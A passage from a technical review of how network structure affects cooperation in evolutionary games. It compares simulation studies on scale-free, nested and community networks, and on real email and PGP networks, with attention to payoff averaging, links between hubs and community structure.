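A single defector inside the group then destroys it. In the module of 25, an outer member who defects earns 1.2 on average, while the average falls to 0.6 for the other outer members and 0.75 for the central player. They copy the defector almost every time they compare payoffs with it. Vukov and Szabó accordingly saw cooperation decline in steps, with one group lost at each step. The surviving groups earned more than the defectors around them and kept spreading cooperation outwards, but the players they converted soon went back to defecting. Defectors eventually took over at every value of b, more slowly when b and the noise were low.

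The two studies differ in much more than the shape of the network:

| | Santos and Pacheco | Vukov and Szabó's appendix |
|---|---|---|
| How the network grows | Newcomers favour well-connected players | Copies of whole modules join a centre |
| Exponent of the power law | 3 | 2.161 |
| Clustering coefficient | Near 0 in large networks | About 0.74 |
| Links between hubs | Common | None |
| Payoffs | Accumulated | Averaged |
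| Copying rule | Proportional | Noisy |
| Outcome | Cooperators dominate up to b = 2 | Defectors take over at every b |

Every link added to the nested network after the first step runs from the centre of a module to an outermost player, so there are no direct links between hubs or between groups of equal rank. Vukov and Szabó blamed these missing "horizontal" links, but the payoffs or the copying rule could also be responsible.

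### A hub and a leaf under two payoff rules

Suppose, for example, that a cooperating hub has 50 links, 30 of them to cooperators. One of its neighbours is a defecting leaf (a player with very few links), whose only other neighbour is a cooperator. The temptation is again 1.5 and copying is proportional.

| | Accumulated payoffs | Averaged payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub earns | 30 | 0.6 |
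| Defecting leaf earns | 3 | 1.5 |
| Leaf copies hub, when it looks at it | 36% | Never |
| Hub copies leaf, when it looks at it | Never | 60% |

With averaged payoffs, the hub would earn only 0.98 even if all its other neighbours cooperated, and it would still copy the leaf 35% of the time.

Maciejewski and colleagues describe a similar loss in the donation game on a star, where a single hub is linked to N leaves that have no other neighbours. With accumulated payoffs, a cooperating leaf raises the hub's payoff by the full benefit B. With averaged payoffs, the leaf raises the hub's payoff by only B/N, while a cooperating hub still gives every leaf the full B.

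Wu, Xu and Wang replied directly to Santos and Pacheco in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* They averaged payoffs on Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 players and tried three rules: copying the best, proportional copying and noisy copying. Cooperators survived up to b = 2 under the first two rules, but at low levels over much of the range. With proportional copying, they were almost absent above b = 1.4. With noisy copying, they died out above a threshold. The results were broadly the same on a random network where every player had four links. When Wu and colleagues accumulated payoffs instead and kept proportional copying, cooperators dominated again.

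These simulations also help explain the extinction on the nested network. They used the same payoffs and noisy rule as Vukov and Szabó's appendix, and one of their noise levels, 0.02, was also the same. Yet cooperators survived at low temptations on the Barabási–Albert network but at no temptation on the nested one. Averaging and noise are therefore probably not enough to cause the extinction, and the structure of the nested network must contribute. The comparison isn't perfect, since Wu and colleagues had all players update at once and ran only 11,000 rounds, so they could have missed a very slow decline.

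Szolnoki and colleagues changed the payoff rule gradually, using

payoff = w × (accumulated payoff) + (1 − w) × (averaged payoff).

Cooperators dominated at w = 1, but at w = 0 they almost vanished when b exceeded 1.2. Surprisingly, at b = 1.5 they held most of the hubs for almost every w above zero, and strategies kept spreading from hubs to leaves until payoffs were fully averaged. The example above suggests a reason, since the hub earns more than the leaf once w exceeds about 0.03. When w was close to zero, however, hubs changed strategy too often to maintain cooperation around them.

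### When playing many games is a burden

A hub profits from its many games only if its average payoff per game is positive. With a fee h per game, the hub in the example earns 30 − 50h and the leaf earns 3 − 2h, so the leaf overtakes the hub once h exceeds 0.56, even though payoffs accumulate.

*Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) added a participation fee to games on Barabási–Albert networks with an average of eight links per player. Hubs led other players to cooperate when the fee was below 0.24. At a fee of 0.3, the scale-free networks had more cooperators than a random network in which every player had eight links, but only up to a temptation of 1.4. This limit fell to 1.1 at a fee of 0.6, and at a fee of 1 the scale-free networks no longer had an advantage. The fee had no effect on the random network, where everyone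 paid the same amount.

When the fee exceeded about 2, hubs lost so much that leaves became the players others copied. Many leaves kept their starting strategies for more than 300,000 rounds, so the share of cooperators stayed near its initial one half. A researcher who stopped the simulation early could easily mistake this for stable cooperation.

The donation game creates a similar burden, because a cooperator loses c in every game with a defector. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, varied B from 1 to 2 and set c = B − 1. Cooperation survived only near B = 1.1, where the benefit is 11 times the cost. Cooperation did much better in the prisoner's dilemma in which an exploited cooperator gets 0. Their test was also harsher than Santos and Pacheco's, since everyone started as a defector and cooperators appeared only through rare random switches.

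Under these conditions, as the average number of links per player rose from 4 to 16, cooperation fell when payoffs were accumulated and rose when they were averaged, so the gap between the two rules narrowed. Ichinose and Sayama attribute the fall to the larger number of defectors around a new cooperator, and the rise to the greater chance that rare cooperators are neighbours.

Hubs also reliably keep their strategies only if players care mainly about earnings. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) combined the copying of higher earners with conformity, a tendency to follow the local majority. Hubs could then adopt the strategy of poorer neighbours. When players gave the two motives equal weight on average, cooperation on scale-free networks fell considerably at an enhancement factor of 3. Santos and others had reported in 2008 that scale-free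 networks supported more cooperation than a ring of players, but this advantage tended to disappear in longer runs, even without conformity.

### The order in which cooperation spreads

If hubs drive cooperation, it should spread mainly from players with many links to players with few. Vilone, Capraro and Ramasco (2018), in *Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks*, tested this on a scale-free network of 2,000 players in which only those with exactly 30 links started as cooperators. Payoffs accumulated, and b was 1.4.

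When players copied the best, 98% of conversions to cooperation went from a better-connected player to a less-connected one, compared with 69% under proportional copying. Chance alone would produce some bias in this direction, because a player's neighbours tend to have more links than the player does, on average about 1.6 times as many in this network. In actual conversions, the copied player had about 7 times as many links as the player who converted when players copied the best, and 5.8 times as many under proportional copying.

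Even well-connected cooperators could invade only if there were enough of them at the start for some to be neighbours and earn from each other. On networks where the number of links varied most between players, starting with the best-connected players worked well. On more moderate scale-free networks, too few players had any given high number of links, so starting with players who had a middling number worked better. Invasions failed on networks where players had nearly equal numbers of links.

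Averaging payoffs reversed the order. Cooperators survived only if they started among players with very few links, and in most of the rare conversions a less-connected player converted a better-connected one. Ichinose and Sayama likewise found that, under averaging, only less-connected players could change the strategies of better-connected ones.

### Clustering and the distance between hubs

Barabási–Albert networks have few triangles, while the nested network has many, so high clustering might be the problem. *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks* (Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora, 2008) isolated this factor with a growth rule in which a newcomer who links to one player may also link to that player's neighbours. The rule made it possible to raise the clustering coefficient from 0 to 0.65 without changing the distribution of links. Payoffs accumulated and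 copying was proportional.

Clustering helped cooperation at first. At the highest clustering setting, almost everyone cooperated up to b = 2, whereas cooperation declined steadily on the unclustered networks. In the clustered networks, leaves around a hub were linked to each other as well as to the hub, so they still earned something from cooperation if the hub defected.

But cooperation on the clustered networks collapsed between b = 2 and 2.5, while on the unclustered networks it declined more gradually. Without clustering, defection spread first among players with few or a moderate number of links and reached the hubs last, whereas with high clustering it spread at about the same time among players with any number of links.

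Another highly clustered scale-free network gave the opposite result. In *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2009) used a growth rule that lets only a small set of active players receive new links. Players eventually become inactive, so the network grows into a long chain of dense clusters. Its power-law exponent is 3, as in the Barabási–Albert network, and its clustering coefficient is about 0.83.

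Everyone cooperated on both networks up to b = 1.4, but beyond that cooperation fell much faster on the chain. At b = 2, when players averaged four links, cooperation on the chain was half the level on the Barabási–Albert network. When they averaged eight, it was zero on the chain and about 0.4 on the Barabási–Albert network.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between hubs. The shortest path between two players with at least 50 links passed through more than 100 other players on the chain, but little more than one on the Barabási–Albert network.

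To see why the distance between hubs matters, suppose a cooperating hub and a defecting hub are connected only through a go-between. The defecting hub's followers have all defected, so it earns nothing from them. When the go-between cooperates, it earns 1 from the cooperating hub, while the defecting hub earns b from the go-between. Since b is above 1, the defecting hub never copies the go-between. It also can't copy the far richer cooperating hub, because the two aren't linked. In simulations with ten players between the hubs, one side stayed cooperative and the other almost entirely defected. When the hubs were directly linked, the defecting side first collapsed and then converted to full cooperation.

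Peng and Li had found that similar intermediary nodes favour cooperation, but only if players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less. Under the rule used by Li and colleagues, players never do so, and the same structure protects the defecting hub.

The nested network also separates its hubs, since every route between two of them passes through a player with at most nine links. Vukov and Szabó therefore seem right to suspect the missing horizontal links, particularly if links between hubs are the ones that matter. Ichinose and Sayama note a milder version of the effect in Barabási–Albert networks, where shuffling the links without changing how many each player has slightly reduces cooperation.

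It is unclear whether accumulated payoffs would have preserved cooperation on the nested network. In the module of 25, a defecting hub would earn 6 from the four cooperators linked to it, while each of them would earn only 4. The tight groups would lose the advantage that protected them. A cooperating hub would also gain strength, but it could not directly convert a defecting hub because the two would not be linked.

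### Scale-free networks under weak selection

The simulations of hubs mostly use strong selection. Under weak selection, the ranking of networks changes. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, calculated critical benefit-to-cost ratios for the donation game with death-birth updating on networks of 50 players with about four links each. The ratio was 4.57 on a random network with equal numbers of links, 4.60 on a small-world network (a ring of local links with some rewired at random) and 5.12 on a Barabási–Albert network. In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025), simulations with 100 players also tended to give higher critical ratios when the numbers of links were more unequal.

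This does not contradict Santos and Pacheco, because the hub mechanism has little chance to work in the model of Xiong and colleagues. Each player there plays with one random neighbour per step, so a hub earns no more on average than a leaf with a similar mix of neighbours. Under weak selection, even a large payoff advantage would have little influence. The starting conditions also differ, since a critical ratio concerns a single cooperator among defectors, whereas Santos and Pacheco's hubs started with many cooperating neighbours.

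In the 2025 simulations, however, the disadvantage of scale-free networks reversed when links to well-connected players carried less weight. Xiong and colleagues let one player count its neighbours' payoffs partly as its own, which lowered the critical ratio. The effect grew roughly in proportion to that player's number of links, so hubs can matter under weak selection too. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026) reports that some uneven distributions of social information among players can promote cooperation on a scale-free network. On an even network, cooperation did best when everyone had the same information.

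The ranking can also depend on whether players ever change strategy at random. In *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025), they do, so neither strategy can take over permanently, and a strategy succeeds if it is the more common one in the long run. By this measure, unequal numbers of links made the conditions for cooperation easier to meet under both weak and strong selection.

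## Links between communities in scale-free networks

Barabási–Albert networks have hubs but no communities. The nested network on which cooperation always died out has communities, but their hubs are never directly linked. Chen, Fu and Wang (2007), in *Prisoner's Dilemma on community networks*, studied scale-free networks that have communities and can also have direct links between hubs. They report that fewer links between communities lead to more cooperation if the total number of links stays the same, but the total changes in two of their three comparisons.

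### How the communities grow

Each of M communities starts with m0 players, all linked to one another. One of these founders in each community is also linked to the corresponding founder in every other community. New players then arrive one at a time. Each joins a random community and makes m links inside it and n links outside it, where n is at most m. For both kinds of link, new players favour those who already have many links.

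Each newcomer adds m + n links, so the average player has about 2(m + n). The split between m and n hardly affects how quickly a player gains links. After t newcomers, a player with k links gains on average about k/(2t) links from the next one, as in a Barabási–Albert network. Two networks with the same m + n therefore have nearly the same distribution of links and differ mainly in which players the links connect.

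Chen and colleagues adapted this growth rule from *An evolving network model with community structure* (Li and Maini, 2005). In the original, a newcomer makes outside links only with probability α, and it prefers players who already have many outside links, so some players come to specialise in linking communities. With m = 3, n = 1 and α = 0.3, as in one of Li and Maini's examples, only about 9% of links run between communities. Chen and colleagues dropped α, so every newcomer makes n outside links.

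Their simulations had 6,000 players in three communities of equal size, with half the players cooperating at the start. As in Santos and Pacheco's study, payoffs accumulated and the chance of copying was proportional to the payoff difference. All players updated at once in each round, and each run lasted more than 11,000 rounds. The reported share of cooperators is an average over the last 1,000 rounds of 40 runs, each with a new network and starting arrangement.

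### Three comparisons

One comparison varied the ratio m/n while holding the average number of links fixed at 4, 6, 8 or 12. At each average, a higher ratio gave more cooperation for most values of b between 1 and 2. The table shows what this means for an average of 8, with m0 = 4 and 23,973 links in total.

| Links per newcomer | Links between communities | Share of all links | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
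| 2 inside, 2 outside | 11,979 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 3 inside, 1 outside | 5,991 | 25% | 0.42 |
| 4 inside, 0 outside | 3 | 0.01% | 0.67 |

Random linking would put two thirds of the links between communities, so even the network in the top row has a weak community structure. In the bottom row, only the three links between founders connect the communities. None of the simulated networks has more than 3 but fewer than about 6,000 inter-community links, so the results don't show whether a few hundred would help or harm. Varying Li and Maini's α would be a natural way to fill this gap.

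In another comparison, Chen and colleagues kept n at 1 and raised m, and cooperation fell. Going from m = 1 to m = 3, for example, doubles the average number of links from 4 to 8 and cuts the share of links that run between communities from a half to a quarter. The smaller share alone should have raised cooperation, so the harm from having more neighbours evidently outweighed the benefit of better-separated communities.

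Raising n while keeping m at 3 also lowered cooperation. Going from n = 1 to n = 3 raises the average number of links from 8 to 12 and the share of links between communities from 25% to 50%. Judging by the other comparisons, both changes lower cooperation, so their effects can't be separated here. Only the comparison at a fixed average number of links isolates the effect of links between communities.

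### Hub links, loops and shared followers

Chen and colleagues offer separate explanations for the effect of the total number of links and the effect of the ratio m/n.

To explain the total, Chen and colleagues point to direct links between hubs. They found that, when players in their networks had few links on average, the founders with links to other communities were always the largest hubs in their own communities. With larger m or n, other early players can overtake these founders, and two founders who start without a link never gain one. Chen and colleagues infer that direct links between the largest hubs become rarer, but they report no count. They also cite the general finding that cooperation is harder when players have more neighbours.

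Links between hubs cannot easily explain the effect of m/n. At a fixed m + n, each early newcomer makes the same number of links to other early players, whatever the value of m/n. Replacing links within communities with links between them should therefore leave the total number of links between hubs much the same and increase the number that join hubs of different communities.

Chen and colleagues suggest that loops, or closed chains of links, explain the effect of the ratio. They argue that loops amplify the spread of cooperation and that players in different communities rarely form them, so networks with more inter-community links have fewer loops. This conjecture is wrong if taken literally, because the number of independent loops in a connected network is the number of links minus the number of players plus 1, which is 17,974 for every row of the table. Short loops such as triangles may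 become rarer, but such networks already have few of them. Li and Maini measured a clustering coefficient of only 0.027 in one of their networks.

Shared followers seem a more likely cause, though Chen and colleagues did not test this mechanism. A defecting hub normally loses income because its followers copy it and defect too. But if each of its 40 followers is also linked to a cooperating hub in another community, and half of them are cooperating at any time, the defecting hub earns 30 from them at b = 1.5, while a cooperating hub in the same position would earn 20. Such shared followers are common when newcomers make many links outside their community and prefer hubs. The go-betweens in Li and colleagues' simulations protected defecting hubs in the same way, and Perc and colleagues found that influential players promote cooperation only if they do not share neighbours.

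Network size may also contribute. With n = 0, the population consists of three almost separate Barabási–Albert networks of 2,000 players each, and in later simulations cooperation was somewhat lower on larger networks of this type. Chen and colleagues state that their results hold for other population sizes and numbers of communities, but this does not rule out a size effect, because separating the communities always makes the networks smaller.

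### Communities joined by their hubs

If shared followers are the problem, communities should do best when only their hubs have links to other communities. Cooper, Lewis-Pye and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing social cooperation*, built networks of this kind. Each newcomer either founds a community and becomes its hub, or joins an existing community at random. The s-th newcomer founds a community with probability

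1 / [ln(s + e)]^a,

where e is the base of natural logarithms and the exponent a controls how many communities there are. With a = 0 every player founds its own community and the network is simply random, while a very large a gives a single Barabási–Albert network.

A new hub makes σd links to randomly chosen earlier hubs. An ordinary member makes d links, each of which goes to someone in the member's own community with probability η, the cohesion, and otherwise to anyone in the network. Either way, the member is more likely to link to well-connected players. At η = 1, all links between communities are links between hubs.

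Cooper and colleagues ran their main simulations with 30,000 players and a = 1.2, σ = 2, η = 1 and d = 4. About 7% of players were hubs, so communities had about 14 members on average. Under the growth rule, roughly 13% of links ran between communities, and a typical hub had 16 links to other hubs. Hubs had a very strong influence over their communities. The first player to join a community can link only to the hub, so it links to the hub four times and plays it four times per round.

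Players accumulated payoffs and copied by the noisy rule, with noise of 0.04. At b = 1.7, nearly everyone cooperated in almost every run, even when only a quarter of the players cooperated at the start. Cooperation was much less reliable on Barabási–Albert networks with the same number of players and the same d. Some runs ended with cooperation well above the average and others well below it, so the averages that most studies report can describe an outcome that hardly ever occurs.

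The number of links per player also mattered far less on the community networks with a close to 1, where cooperation hardly depended on d from 3 up to 21. On the Barabási–Albert networks, cooperation was highest at d = 2 and fell rapidly as d rose. The harm that Chen and colleagues found from raising m can therefore be avoided in a network with communities.

When ordinary members of 10,000-player networks could also link outside their community, cooperation fell or stayed the same as cohesion rose from 0 to 0.5, then rose to its highest level as cohesion approached 1. For d above 2, cooperation was high only when cohesion was near 1. Chen and colleagues saw only a rise, but their rule that n cannot exceed m means that newcomers always make at least half their links within their own community. They therefore explored only the range in which Cooper and colleagues also saw cooperation rise.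 The two results are only loosely comparable, because one population had three communities and the other had hundreds.

To explain their results, Cooper and colleagues simulated a single community whose hub never changed strategy. Any player who compared itself with the hub copied it. A defecting hub scored higher at the start, but a cooperating hub was ahead after one round and far ahead after two. All communities with a defecting hub ended in full defection, and most with a cooperating hub ended in full cooperation. In the whole network, the cooperating hubs that survive the first round convert the defecting hubs next to them, as on Barabási–Albert networks.

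This explanation requires communities small enough for a hub to control. When Cooper and colleagues capped communities at 30 members, the share of cooperators at b = 2 rose from about 0.94 to above 0.96. It also requires enough links between hubs. When a was close to 1, raising σ from 1 to 1.75 increased cooperation, and for d of 3 or more, any σ between 1.75 and 4 produced high levels of cooperation.

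The simulations do not fully isolate the effect of who holds the links between communities, because lowering the cohesion both gives such links to ordinary members and increases the total number of links between communities. A cleaner test would keep that number fixed and move the links from hubs to ordinary members. The result also depends on the use of accumulated payoffs. Cooper and colleagues suggest that, with averaged payoffs, hubs might need more influence over their communities to keep cooperation high.

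Communities in real networks do not necessarily have this form either. *Diversity and critical behavior in prisoner's dilemma game* notes that many real scale-free networks consist of nested modules, which keep hubs apart.

### How many links between hubs?

Several studies suggest that cooperation in scale-free networks depends on links between hubs. Szabó and Fáth write that cooperation "evaporates" when these links are removed. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (2009) describes a milder effect, with cooperation falling notably but staying higher than on networks where players have similar numbers of links. But deleting links also leaves the hubs with fewer links, so a better test rearranges links without changing how many each player has. In *The different cooperative behaviors on a kind of scale-free networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2013) compared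 networks that differed in this way and concluded that direct connections between well-connected players had a crucial influence on cooperation.

More such connections are not always better. Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, started with Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 players with four links each on average. They repeatedly swapped the ends of two links, which left each player's number of links unchanged. They then calculated a value S between 0 and 1, which is high when hubs mostly link to one another. To get S, they multiplied the numbers of links held by the two players at the ends of each link, added up the products, and divided by the largest possible sum.

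With the same copying rule and payoffs as Chen and colleagues, cooperation was highest when S was between about 0.35 and 0.45 and low at high S, where most hubs defected. At b = 1.31, the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs also peaked at S = 0.4. All the networks had the same distribution of links, so this distribution alone cannot determine how much players cooperate.

These results are compatible with those of Cooper and colleagues. In Nath and colleagues' networks, a hub can gain a link to another hub only by giving up a link to someone else. At high S, hubs form a core with fewer ordinary followers, and ordinary players mostly link to each other. Cooper and colleagues instead added links between hubs, so the hubs kept their followers.

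A link between two hubs lets them earn payoffs from each other, and also compare payoffs and copy each other. Wang, Wang and Perc (2014), in *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation*, separated these functions by placing each player on two networks, or layers. Players earned payoffs from their neighbours on one layer and copied neighbours on the other. Each player had the same number of links on both layers, but the links could connect them to different players.

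Each layer was a scale-free network of about 10,000 players with an average of four links each. It could be neutral, assortative (hubs tend to link to hubs) or disassortative (hubs tend to link to players with few links). Players copied strategies with some randomness, and Wang and colleagues varied the temptation to defect and the payoff of an exploited cooperator.

When both layers were identical, making them equivalent to a single network, assortative linking reduced cooperation. Disassortative linking also reduced it under most conditions, but cooperation survived slightly longer on a strongly disassortative network than on a neutral one when the temptation to defect was high and exploited cooperators took a loss. Wang and colleagues attribute this to isolation, which lets cooperating hubs keep their strategy because no defecting hub is next to them.

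When the layers differed, cooperation fell in every combination. Hubs that played with hubs but compared themselves mainly with poorly connected players earned more from one another, but defectors with few links could easily reach them. Hubs that copied hubs but played mainly with poorly connected players could reinforce each other's cooperation, but their payoffs were too low to sustain it. On neutral layers, cooperators usually formed one or two giant clusters. Changing either layer broke these into many small ones, which defectors could invade more easily.

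Wang and colleagues' networks have no built-in communities, but the result is relevant to networks that do. Hubs that link communities probably need to both play with and copy one another, as they do in Cooper and colleagues' model. Hubs that do only one of these may be much less useful.

Under weak selection, the advice is nearly the opposite, because a hub's payoff advantage then has little effect. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* tested 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones, and found that weaker ties between hubs promoted cooperation in both two-player and group games.

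### Communities without hubs

The benefits of communities in these models seem to depend on hubs. *Structural heterogeneity mediates the effect of community structure on cooperation* (2012) tested this by limiting how many links any player on a community network could have. A low limit keeps players' numbers of links similar, while a high one lets hubs form. Players used proportional copying, as in Chen and colleagues' study. Community structure reduced cooperation when players had similar numbers of links. As the numbers became more unequal, the effect became positive and grew.

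Liu, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on highly clustered community networks*, also found a negative effect on a network where players had similar numbers of links and the clustering coefficient could be adjusted. Cooperation fell as clustering increased, at every temptation they tried. It was also lower when communities were larger. By contrast, Assenza and colleagues found that clustering helped cooperation on scale-free networks up to a temptation of about 2, so tight groups may help mainly when they surround a hub.

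### Public goods on community networks

Zhang, Yang and Zhu (2022), in *The evolution of cooperation in the public goods game*, studied the same question in group games. They used scale-free networks of 500 players in four communities. Each new player makes two links inside its own community and, with probability q, one to another community.

When players copied others by the noisy rule, the population switched from full defection to full cooperation as the enhancement factor r increased. The switch occurred at a higher r when there were more links between communities. Zhang and colleagues seem to place it near r = 1.6 for q = 0.2 and near r = 2.5 for q = 0.8. They conclude that community structure promotes cooperation.

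But raising q adds links without removing any, just as raising n does in Chen and colleagues' networks. Under the growth rule, the average player has 4.4 links at q = 0.2 and 5.6 at q = 0.8, so the average group, made up of a player and its neighbours, grows from 5.4 to 6.6 members. Larger groups need a higher r before a contribution earns back what the player put in. But the average group grows by only 22%, while r at the switch rises by more than half, so group size may not account for the whole effect. Varying q while keeping the number of links fixed would settle this.

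Zhang and colleagues report a modularity of 0.824 at q = 0 and 0.644 at q = 0.5. A division into four communities cannot have a modularity above 0.75, because at least a quarter of the links would fall inside them by chance. The figure of 0.824 must therefore refer to a finer division than the four communities in the model.

Cooperation at such low values of r is less surprising given that a cooperator in this model contributes 1 in total, however many games it plays, so a hub contributes very little to each game. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013), a review, explains that this arrangement can let cooperators take over uneven networks at values of r where they cannot survive on regular ones. It also reports that cooperation in public goods games starts at a lower r when players tend to link to others with very different numbers of links. Links between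 hubs may therefore be less useful in group games than in Cooper and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule in which players do not copy each other. A player compares its payoff with an aspiration level, which is what it would earn if each of its links yielded as much as its neighbours' links do on average. The further the payoff falls short, the more likely the player is to switch to the other strategy. Cooperation was again lower when there were more links between communities.

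In populations that mixed the two rules, cooperation at r = 2 declined slightly as the share of players who copied others rose to about 79%, then climbed steeply towards full cooperation as that share rose further. Links between communities made only a modest difference. When 40% of players copied others, the share of cooperators fell from 0.29 at q = 0.2 to 0.24 at q = 0.8.

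## Real social networks compared with randomised copies

In most models with built-in communities, adding links between communities also changes the total number of links or how they are distributed among players. Researchers who start from a real social network can avoid this by shuffling its links so that every player keeps the same number of links, then running the same game on the original and the shuffled copy.

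### What shuffling removes

Suppose player A is linked to B, and C to D. The researcher replaces these two links with one between A and D and one between C and B, unless either already exists. Each player still has the same number of links. After many such swaps on randomly chosen pairs of links, the hubs remain, but chance alone determines who is linked to whom, and the communities disappear.

If cooperation is equally common on the original and the copy, the number of links each player has is probably enough to explain it, although two opposing effects could also cancel out. If it differs, the arrangement of the links must matter, but communities may not be the cause. Shuffling also breaks up triangles and removes any tendency of well-connected players to link to one another, so the difference shows the combined effect of communities and these features, which usually accompany them. Assenza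 and colleagues found that clustering can change cooperation even when every player's number of links stays the same, and Nath and colleagues found the same for links between hubs.

### An email network and a network of trust

Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008), in *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, applied this test to two real networks. The first links pairs of email addresses at the University Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, Spain, if each address had sent the other at least one email. The second links pairs of users of the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) who have vouched for each other by signing each other's encryption keys.

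Half of the players cooperated at the start. Players accumulated payoffs, and all of them simultaneously copied the best earner in their neighbourhood. Lozano and colleagues let each population settle for 750 rounds, measured the share of cooperators over the next 500, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs.

| | Email network | PGP network |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,133 | 10,680 |
| Average number of links | 9.6 | 4.6 |
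| Clustering coefficient | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Cooperation as b rises from 1 to 2 | Falls from nearly 100% to about 15% | Varies by at most 10%, except at b = 2 |
| Compared with the shuffled copy, at low b | Higher | Lower |
| Compared with the shuffled copy, at high b | Lower | Higher |

The two shuffled copies behaved similarly, even though players in the email network have twice as many links on average as those in the PGP network. The difference between the original networks must therefore come from how their links are arranged. In the email network, the arrangement helped cooperation when the temptation to defect was low and hindered it when the temptation was high. The PGP network showed the opposite pattern, so real social structure did not consistently help or hinder cooperation.

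To find the cause, Lozano and colleagues divided each network into communities using an algorithm that searches for the division with the highest modularity. The email communities had many links to one another, while the PGP communities had few. The PGP communities also often had a local hub, a player linked to most other members but not necessarily a hub in the whole network. Lozano and colleagues measured how many more links the best-connected member of each community had than average. The difference was about 5 in the email network and ranged from 5 to 35 in the PGP network.

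A local hub can stabilise its community because most members copy its strategy. If a member on the edge picks up a different strategy from outside, the hub's influence makes it harder for that strategy to spread. Email communities lack such hubs, so each is strongly affected by neighbouring communities. In the simulations, the share of cooperators rose and fell at roughly the same times across email communities, but varied independently in each PGP community.

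Well-connected players also link to one another much more in the PGP network than in the email network, a difference that shuffling removes. The correlation between neighbouring players' numbers of links is 0.24 in the PGP network and 0.08 in the email network. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of linking reduced cooperation on scale-free networks, so it might be one reason why the PGP network did worse than its copy at low temptations.

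### Four artificial networks

Lozano and colleagues could not separate the effect of local hubs from that of links between communities using only two real networks, so they built four artificial ones, each with 10,000 players in 75 communities. The communities were random networks without hubs in two of them and small Barabási–Albert networks with hubs in the other two. Within each pair, one network had many links between communities and the other had few. In all four, the links between communities joined players chosen at random.

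The numbers of links in the table follow from the probabilities that Lozano and colleagues give, with one exception. For the network without hubs and with many links between communities, the stated probability of 0.05 would give each player about 490 links outside their community. That is incompatible with the reported clustering coefficient of 0.031, which suggests about 25.

| Local hubs | Links between communities | Links per player inside | Links per player outside | Cooperation |
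|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Many | 20 | About 25 | Falls even more than on the email network as b rises |
| No | Few | 20 | 7 | Has a lower maximum and falls more sharply |
| Yes | Many | 6 | 3.5 | High |
| Yes | Few | 6 | 0.15 | Stays close to one half |

The artificial network without hubs and with many links between communities was meant to resemble the email network, and the one with hubs and few links between communities was meant to resemble the PGP network. Each reproduced the general pattern found on its real counterpart, although cooperation was mostly lower. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the artificial networks had little else in common with the real ones.

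In the other two networks, only one of the factors changes. Adding links between communities that had hubs raised cooperation. Removing links between communities without hubs lowered the maximum level of cooperation and made it more sensitive to the temptation to defect. Lozano and colleagues conclude that local hubs mainly protect cooperation as the temptation rises, while links between communities mainly raise the level of cooperation.

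The second conclusion seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found more cooperation with fewer links between communities. Different copying rules are probably not the main reason. Lozano and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their simulations with the proportional rule that Chen and colleagues used, although the decline was steeper on both real networks.

A more likely reason is that the links joined different kinds of players. When Chen and colleagues separated their communities almost completely, the three remaining links joined founders, who are usually hubs, so cooperation could still pass from one hub to another. In the artificial PGP-like network, the few links between communities joined random players, most of whom had little influence. Each community probably ended up with its main hub's initial strategy. Since half the players started as cooperators, about half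 the communities would then cooperate whatever the temptation, which is what the simulations showed. More links would give cooperation a chance to spread to the other communities.

This kind of stability preserves defection as well as cooperation, which makes it less impressive. However, Lozano and colleagues report similar results on the real PGP network when anywhere from 30% to 70% of players cooperated at the start, so the outcome there does not simply repeat the starting share.

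The comparison between communities with and without hubs also has a weakness, because players in the communities without hubs had more than three times as many internal links, and having more neighbours often makes cooperation harder. The labels "few" and "many" for links between communities also mean different things in the two pairs. Players in the "few" network without hubs had twice as many outside links as players in the "many" network with hubs. A cleaner test would give all four networks the same total number of links and change only their arrangement.

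### How many defectors it takes

In a follow-up, *Community connectivity and heterogeneity*, Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008) tested how well cooperation, once established, survives an attack. They started with everyone cooperating, then turned the players with the highest betweenness into defectors, who could later switch back like anyone else. A player has high betweenness when many of the shortest paths between other players run through them. Lozano and colleagues compare the attack to bribing or blackmailing people in key positions in an organisation.

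In the email network, a single defector with the highest betweenness could end cooperation entirely if the temptation was high enough. Turning six players, about 0.5% of the network, into defectors was enough at any temptation. In the PGP network, it took at least a quarter of the players, around 2,670. Choosing the players with the most links rather than the highest betweenness gave very similar results.

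The reason seems to be the same as before. A defector surrounded by cooperators has the highest payoff in the area, so its neighbours copy it. Defection usually stayed within the community where it began in the PGP network, but spread easily between communities in the email network.

Starting with more defectors did not always reduce cooperation more in the email network. Lozano and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 13 players, where a central player is linked to three others, each at the centre of a small group. If only the central player defects, it earns 3b from its three neighbours, who each earn 3. They all copy it, and defection takes over. But if one of these neighbours also starts as a defector, the central player earns only 2b. If b is below 1.5, the other two neighbours still earn more than that, 3 each, so they keep cooperating. Defectors placed close together exploit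 the same players and earn nothing from each other.

The artificial networks again behaved broadly like the real ones, and cooperation collapsed quickly in the email-like network. But in the PGP-like network, cooperation declined gradually as the number of inserted defectors grew, whereas in the real PGP network it collapsed suddenly. Local hubs and sparse links between communities evidently do not fully explain the real PGP network's behaviour.

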